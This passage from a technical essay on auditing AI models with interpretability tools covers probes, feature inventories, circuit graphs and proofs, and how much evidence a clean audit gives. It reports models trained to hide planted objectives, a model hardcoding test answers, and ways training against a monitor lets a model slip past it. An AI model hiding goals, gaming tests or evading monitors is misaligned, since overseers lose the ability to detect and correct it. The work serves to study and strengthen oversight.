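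They also tested three ways of combining ten probes in the penalty, each at four strengths. Averaging the probes' scores left a mean of 39% of answers toxic, as did picking a probe at random for each batch. Using the probes in turn left 35%. This small difference is consistent with Libon and colleagues' results with updated probes, where the target also changes during training, but it is weak support because each run had only 100 test prompts.

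### Finding a shortcut in chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues' X-ray experiment shows what an inventory can do that a single planned probe cannot. The classifier was trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with the disease had a drain and no other patient did, so detecting either one would fit the training labels.

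The researchers first kept the 120 of the autoencoder's 12,288 features that best separated images with and without the disease. A language model then scored each feature from 0 to 10 based on what it highlighted. When the researchers prompted the model to judge whether a feature marked a tube or drain, 24 features scored at least 8. When they prompted it to judge only whether a feature marked something that was not real evidence of the disease, 38 did, including features that marked heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of images.

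They used these features to sort 600 more images into pairs whose two images differed in how strongly the suspect features responded. The average difference within the pairs gave one direction in the activations. They added as many as seven more directions that captured how the differences varied, and trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on any of these directions.

The score was accuracy in the worst of four groups: patients with and without the disease, each with and without a drain. Ordinary training scored 33.3%, and training on balanced data scored 56.0%. With several directions from the inventory, the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases, although nobody had labelled the drains to find those directions. Eight directions worked better than one, even when the pairs came from human labels. A drain can run across either lung at different angles,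 so one direction may not describe it fully.

The experiment is good evidence of coverage, because the inventory contained the shortcut and a fairly simple search found it, even when the prompt did not mention drains. However, the test set had only 25 patients per group, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The search also used disease labels, which led straight to the drains because the two always appeared together in training. An auditor may lack this advantage, since no comparable label would cut a language model's features down to 120 candidates for an unknown hidden goal.

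The experiment also did not test whether an inventory resists selection. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on activations from a frozen network, so training could make the classifier stop using the drain features but could not move the drain to other features.

When Fel and colleagues let the network change, the unwanted information did move. They trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds on images where the background always matched the type of bird, and penalised it for relying on the direction that represented the background. When the penalised direction stayed fixed, the network began to represent the background along another one. Re-estimating the direction every 50 training steps tracked this change and raised accuracy in the worst group from about 85% to 95%.

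In another of their tests, they repeatedly removed the linear trace of the background at one layer of the model. A new linear probe at that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. An auditor with feature lists for several layers might therefore have found the background even if a list for the treated layer missed it.

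### What the list leaves out

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so part of what the model computes is missing from the list of features. The GPT-2 autoencoder in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example leaves 7% of the variance unexplained. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has to add the reconstruction error back to reproduce a model's outputs exactly.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, found larger gaps when they tried to reuse a list of features across models. They trained a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on four language models, so that an auditor could interpret the features once and apply them to later models. The dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the models it was trained on, 59% in a new model from the Mistral family and 73% in one from the Qwen family.

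They then gave the two new models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and trained a second dictionary on whatever the first could not reconstruct. In all six runs, the second dictionary's top-ranked feature was the planted objective, and intervening on the leftover part stopped the behaviour. On Mistral, an ordinary autoencoder trained on the target model did not match this result. An auditor who read only the shared inventory could therefore have missed all the planted objectives, but could have found them by treating the leftover part as a warning sign. These were small, deliberate changes to a model, and an objective that arose in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

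The gaps set a ceiling on the evidence. Suppose that for a fraction u of bad models, the only sign of the problem lies outside the features the auditor reads. Those models pass as often as good ones, so a clean result carries at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{u}\text{ bits}$$

however well the rest of the inventory works. If u is 10%, the ceiling is 3.3 bits. Reaching even the 6.5 bits of a single good probe requires u to be about 1%, and the 22-bit limit from the table would require about one in three million. Selection faces the same ceiling, because a developer who searches about 1/u bad models will probably find one that the list cannot expose.

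To estimate u, an auditor would need to test the inventory on many kinds of bad models. Unexplained variance is not an estimate of u, because the inventory might miss a hidden goal that takes up very little variance, or the variance it misses might be mostly irrelevant detail. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders with much lower reconstruction error did far worse at detecting machine-written text.

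A feature in the list can also be useless because nobody knows what it means. Wu and Che treat a language model's description of a feature as a hypothesis to test on new examples and by changing the feature's activation. This caution seems right, because when Mencattini and colleagues checked several measures of whether a feature stands for a single concept, the expensive one that relies on a language model's explanations did worse than much simpler ones. For the ceiling above, a feature with the wrong label counts as missing unless the auditor notices it some other way.

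*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a feature list helps an auditor. Its 56 models each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The feature list contained the 50 most active features at each token on a set of general prompts, after a filter removed incoherent results. It gave little benefit for any type of model. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

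The list did help in one case. Some of the models had learned to oppose AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent noticed this in one of 16 runs from conversation alone. When it could also see features about regulation and criticism of government, it noticed in eight. If an auditor with these success rates never accused a good model, a clean result would provide 0.09 bits of evidence without the list and 1 bit with it. The agent in the study had to make ten guesses every time, so it would have accused good models too, and the true figures would be lower.

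In another case, the list included the relevant feature, but the agents didn't use it. The audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The list had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same list. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard the list is to use than of how much it contains.

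### Training against a whole inventory

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a whole feature inventory and then measured what the inventory could still detect. The nearest work uses features for other purposes. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to guide instruction tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses autoencoders fitted to a base model to track how ordinary fine-tuning changes its activations. It keeps the autoencoders frozen so that any change in the features comes from the model.

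A developer would probably penalise only the features with worrying labels, perhaps a few dozen. Each active feature is close to a linear probe with a threshold, so if gradients pass through the list, this resembles training against a few dozen frozen probes. The results with probes suggest that a shift in the activations could keep all of these features below their thresholds. The behaviour could then continue through unlabelled features or the part of the activations that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Penalising every change in the list would leave fewer ways for this to happen, but it would also hinder the useful changes that training is meant to make.

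Refitting the autoencoder during training might help, as refitting a probe did, but it would take much more work, and the new features would need new labels each time. Wu and Che's shared dictionary avoids part of this work. The reference models alone determine which of its features are active on a given text, so training the target model cannot change them. The auditor looks at how well the shared features reconstruct the target's activations and at what is left over, so training would have to hide the problem there instead. Wu and Che did not test whether it could.

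## Auditing with an account of the model's circuits

A feature list shows which features are active, but not which of them affect what the model does. A feature for lying might be active because the model is about to lie, or because the user's text contains a lie that the model is about to point out. An account of the model's circuits should distinguish the two cases, since it describes which components affect which others and how strongly.

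In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw such accounts as attribution graphs. The nodes are the tokens of one prompt, the features active on it and the likely outputs, and each edge gives the size of one node's direct effect on another. In one example, they gave a model a made-up name and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had three main paths to the output, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each path ran through features for producing that word's first letter.

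To estimate the size of an account, take 100 components in a fixed order, with effects running only forwards. There are 4,950 possible edges, and choosing 300 of them takes

$$\log_2\binom{4950}{300}\approx 1{,}627\text{ bits}$$

Recording the strength of each edge to 8 bits adds 2,400 bits. The auditor must also state which 100 components the graph contains, which takes another 1,800 bits if they come from a dictionary of 10 million features, the largest that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model. This brings the total to about 5,800 bits.

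The total does not measure how much the account explains. Every edge could be correct while the path that matters is missing, and the last few bits of each edge's strength may make no difference to the output. Two methods of scoring explanations measure this more directly.

### Surprise accounting

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on mathematical approaches to alignment, scores an explanation by adding two quantities, with a lower total being better. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, which is the number of bits of coincidence it points to, or equivalently the number of free choices it contains. The second is how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

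ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves read the same eight yes/no inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of those inputs.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left over, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
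| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is a coin flip, which gives 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR leaves 256 × log2(4/3) bits. The pattern in the NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78%. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the remaining bits by almost exactly as much. The last step is to notice that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and nothing remains to explain. An account of a circuit can therefore seem almost worthless until someone adds the last part.

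ARC suggests comparing the explanation's total, in bits, with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, but if the total is far larger, the explanation has probably missed something. Here, a random circuit of the same shape has a one in 2^23 chance (about one in 8.4 million) of showing the full pattern, so redrawing random circuits until one always outputs TRUE would take at most 23 bits of selection.

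The same accounting shows when a 5,800-bit account is worth having. Suppose a model refuses all of 256 harmful requests. Listing the refusals takes 256 bits, so a 5,800-bit account of them is worse than no account. If a 40-bit account makes each refusal 99% likely, it leaves 3.7 bits of surprise across all 256, for a total of about 44 bits. An attribution graph has even less to explain, because it covers one output token on one prompt, which holds at most 16.6 bits of surprise with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A graph is worth its size only if its parts also explain the model's behaviour on many other prompts, or if most of its edges follow from something simpler.

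These counts depend on what the auditor treats as random by default, just as selection bits depend on the default distribution. The choice is easy for logic gates, but nobody has a natural default for the weights of a trained network, which have undergone an enormous and unknown amount of optimization. ARC hopes to fit explanations as the model trains, partly so that they account for anything training put into the model, including backdoors.

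### Compact proofs

A good explanation should also make it easier to prove things about a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 very small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copied whatever they attended to.

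There are 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the models to write 101 proofs that require less computation. These proofs assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

In a made-up example of how understanding helps, a model has three inputs, x, y and z, which each take 100 values, with y running from 0 to 99. The model behaves safely if the sum of two internal scores is above zero. The first score depends on x and y, and lies between y/10 and y/10 + 1. The second depends on y and z, and lies within 0.5 of 1 − y/10. Checking every combination of inputs takes a million steps. Checking each score separately takes only 20,000, but the lowest first score is 0, at y = 0, and the lowest second score is −9.4, at y = 99. Adding them gives a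 lower bound of −9.4, which is too low to prove that the model is safe.

The bound is poor because it combines two values of y that can't occur together. If we know the second score mostly depends on y, we can move its average for each y, here 1 − y/10, into the first score. The first score is then at least 1 and the remainder of the second is at least −0.5, so the sum is at least 0.5 and the model is safe on every input. The proof still needs only tens of thousands of steps.

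Gross and colleagues used the same trick, which doubled the accuracy they could guarantee with one of their short proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Inputs that might still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2^47 | 13,000 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 | 790,000 |
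| Shorter proof with the averaging trick | 70.2% | 2^21 | 5.0 million |
| Shorter proof without it | 34.9% | 2^21 | 10.9 million |

Longer proofs gave tighter bounds, and among proofs of the same length, those based on a better understanding of the model gave tighter bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine permutations. The more detailed explanation gave the tighter bound, and the paper argues that earlier ones had left some of the networks' behaviour unexplained.

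### A result that a bad model cannot obtain

The theorem behind each of these proofs holds for every network with the same architecture. If a network is right on 60% of inputs, the calculation can't return a figure above 60%, no matter how a developer found or trained the network. The false-pass rate is zero, so the evidence in a clean result has no limit. This is the strongest argument for auditing circuits, because none of the probes or feature lists has this property.

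The developer could see the whole audit and train on its result without doing harm, because raising a valid bound requires making the network either more accurate or easier to prove accurate. Gradients from a probe, by contrast, let a model learn to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The auditor doesn't have to trust the explanation, because a wrong one makes the bound looser but never false.

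If only one good model in 1,000 has a proof short enough to run, finding such a model still takes 10 bits of selection beyond those needed to find a good one. All 10 bits go into choosing among good models, whereas in the first pass/fail example, about two thirds of the selection went into finding bad models that pass.

The guarantee covers only what the theorem states. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is easy to define formally, but nobody has a comparable definition of deception. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy also allows 790,000 wrong answers, so a model that misbehaved on one secret trigger could easily satisfy it. The guarantee would have to exceed 99.999994% to rule out even a single bad input.

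### Why the proofs do not yet reach language models

Proofs of this kind have to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. In a deep network, the problem grows with each layer. If every layer can double the existing error and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after 20 layers is about 10,500, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

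*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gave useful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

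Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof is short only if one feature dominates each neuron. When the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty improves the account without changing the model, so it puts no selection on the model.

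In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved an upper limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or similar substitute can differ from the layer it replaces, over a whole range of rephrasings of a sentence. This is a smaller goal than proving something about the model's behaviour. On GPT-2 the limit was higher in later layers, and attacks found real examples of large gaps there, so loose proofs were not the only cause. Taking the proof into account when training the autoencoder lowered the limit by about 90%. The method cannot yet follow a sentence through the whole model, so they tested each layer separately.

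They also tested how stable the features are. After one word of a sentence was replaced with a synonym, only about 8 or 9 of GPT-2's 20 strongest features remained in the worst layer. After a full paraphrase, about 2 remained. Gemma 2 2B kept about 15 after a synonym and 10 after a paraphrase. In one example, a synonym changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. GPT-2's prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, so some of this instability comes from the model itself. An auditor still can't assume that an account drawn from one wording holds for another.

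### Best guesses and the selection they can bear

ARC doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks, because it is very hard to prove that a system lacks structure. The digits of π, for example, look random, but nobody has proved that they are. ARC therefore prefers "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

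A best guess can fail under selection, because it assumes there are no unlikely coincidences and selection can create them. Suppose ten unexplained terms each add 1 to a score or subtract 1 from it, with random signs. Their sum is typically about 3 in size, while a proof has to allow for 10. One model in 1,024 has all ten terms positive, so a developer who applies 10 bits of selection to the score can reach the worst case of 10.

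The estimate is more robust when it has more terms. With 100 terms, a typical sum is about 10 and the worst case is 100. By Russo and Zou's bound, the highest sum among 1,000 independently trained models averages at most about 37. An auditor who knows that the developer chose from 1,000 models could allow for 37 instead of 100, which is a much better guarantee than a proof would give. This works when the developer ranks finished models, but training on the score with gradients could push all 100 terms in the same direction, and the auditor would then have to allow for the full 100.

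### How much of the computation the graphs cover

Attribution graphs offer no such guarantees, but researchers can draw them for real language models. To do so, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses sparse features to imitate the model's MLPs, the parts that process each token separately. When they replaced all the MLPs in their 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts.

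Error nodes correct the transcoder's mistakes on an individual prompt. They make the output exactly right but explain nothing. Two scores measure how much these nodes matter. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. It defines replacement as the share of paths from prompt to output that avoid error nodes.

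| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The second score is lower because one unexplained step leaves the whole path unexplained. In an example graph from the cross-layer transcoder, paths had 2.3 steps on average. If each step has a 0.8 chance of being explained, independently of the others, the chance that a path of that length is fully explained is 0.8^2.3, or 0.60. With separate transcoders, the average path had 3.7 steps, and a 0.78 chance per step gives a chance of 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40, for the whole path.

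People also need to read the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. They often present an even smaller part of the graph, which they deliberately do not score.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) also found that recovering more of a model's output takes a larger circuit. It studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using attention heads and whole MLPs as components. For a 100-token input, a typical model's graph has about 5 million edges. The most important 0.1% of edges recovered the model's most likely next token, and 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability the model gave to possible next tokens. Recovering more than that required far more edges. Specifying which 1% of the edges to include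 takes about 406,000 bits if any edge could be chosen, but fewer in practice because the same components keep appearing.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested whether trained features are better than the model's own neurons for this purpose. With 10 to 100 units active, one family of transcoders had a higher replacement score than neurons, but another common type did not. Keeping every neuron would give a perfect score of 1.0, but the account would be too large for anyone to read.

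The gaps can hide what an auditor most wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, to write password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The method also took as given which earlier tokens the model attended to. When the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it copying the letter B but not how it identified the right option. In July 2025, an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to break down attention as well.

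Even the visible part of a graph may describe how the transcoder computes something rather than how the model does. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features and comparing the effects in the graph with those in the model. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

A developer who kept retraining until the graphs looked clean would therefore be selecting only on the part of the model's computation that the graphs cover. A bad model could pass if its unwanted behaviour ran through error nodes, or through attention if the graph leaves that out. As with gaps in a feature list, the share of bad models that could pass this way limits how much evidence a clean result provides, and a replacement score of 0.61 does not estimate that share.

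### When two mechanisms look the same

Even an account that covers all of a model's circuits might not be enough for an audit. ARC has long worried about an AI that predicts good camera readings either because things are going well or because someone has tampered with the cameras. ARC hoped that the two cases would always involve different mechanisms inside the model and that an efficient test could tell them apart. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from late 2022, gives about a 20% chance that a sufficiently strong version of this is true.

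The author's best example of a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and testing whether a^n leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail after a few choices of a. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

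Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers. A random composite number has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of passing the Fermat test for every a, so a pass gives 10.3 bits of evidence that the number is prime. Suppose someone searches this range for a multiple of 7 above 7 that passes. They find 1,729, 2,821, 6,601 and 8,911, all of them Carmichael numbers. The test has not changed, but requiring a multiple of 7 has excluded every prime. A developer would have the same problem if they wanted a model that passes an audit and also does something only bad models can do.

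Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and the author knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms without a known efficient test to tell them apart. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found the better ones, and it doesn't show how to construct them. Gradient descent might similarly learn something like the Fermat test while the auditor has no way to find a stronger one. If no efficient test exists, the author argues, interpretability can't solve the problem, however well people understand the model in other respects. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's main aim is still to find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect misalignment.

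### Penalising one dependence

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a whole account of its circuits. In the nearest experiments, Fel and colleagues penalised models for relying on a particular piece of information, rather than for representing it. Under such a penalty, a system that screens job applicants could represent an applicant's gender as long as its score did not depend on it.

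Let z be the activations at some layer, v the direction that represents the unwanted information, and s the model's output score. The simplest penalty is the average of

$$\left(\nabla s(z)\cdot v\right)^2$$

which is zero if a small change along v would not affect the output. Another version multiplies the slope by the amount of the information present, z·v, before squaring. If the output is a linear function of the activations, either penalty is zero only when the output does not depend on v at all. In a nonlinear model, the output could be flat near the training examples and still change further away.

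They tested these penalties on Waterbirds, where the background of each training image always matches the type of bird. Ordinary training scored 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. They found the direction v using 64 birds shown on both backgrounds.

Whether the original probe for the background kept working depended on the penalty. Its AUROC stayed near 1.0 with the simple slope penalty and two related versions, but fell towards 0.5, which is chance, with the penalties that gave the most accurate models. Refitted nonlinear probes failed on those models too. A model can bring the multiplied penalty to zero if it stops using the background or stops representing it, and training often led to the second outcome. When Fel and colleagues applied the penalties at a middle layer, accuracy was lower,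 at 86% to 94%, but the original probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 with all of them. High accuracy alone was therefore not evidence that the old audit still worked.

The second experiment measured sycophancy as how often a language model abandons its answer to a factual question when the user objects. OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, becomes more sycophantic when trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yet an AI judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, so removing suspicious pairs hardly helped. Fel and colleagues instead used the multiplied penalty to stop the model's preference between two answers from depending on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before this stage of training, and the model kept nearly all the improvement on other benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Some penalties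 that had worked on Waterbirds failed in this experiment.

The original sycophancy probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. If the scores are normally distributed, the evidence from an average clean reading fell by about half, from 6.2 bits to 3.2, even though the penalty targeted what the model used and not what it represented. A newly fitted linear probe still separated the examples perfectly.

Each of these penalties acts on a single dependence, which is roughly like one edge in a circuit account. The sycophancy penalty would not stop a model from giving in to users for a reason that the chosen direction doesn't capture. On Waterbirds, even the one edge had to be updated during training, because the network encoded the background along a new direction whenever the penalised one stayed fixed. Training against a graph of 300 edges would probably mean redrawing it many times, and would still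 leave the error nodes as a route that no penalty covers.
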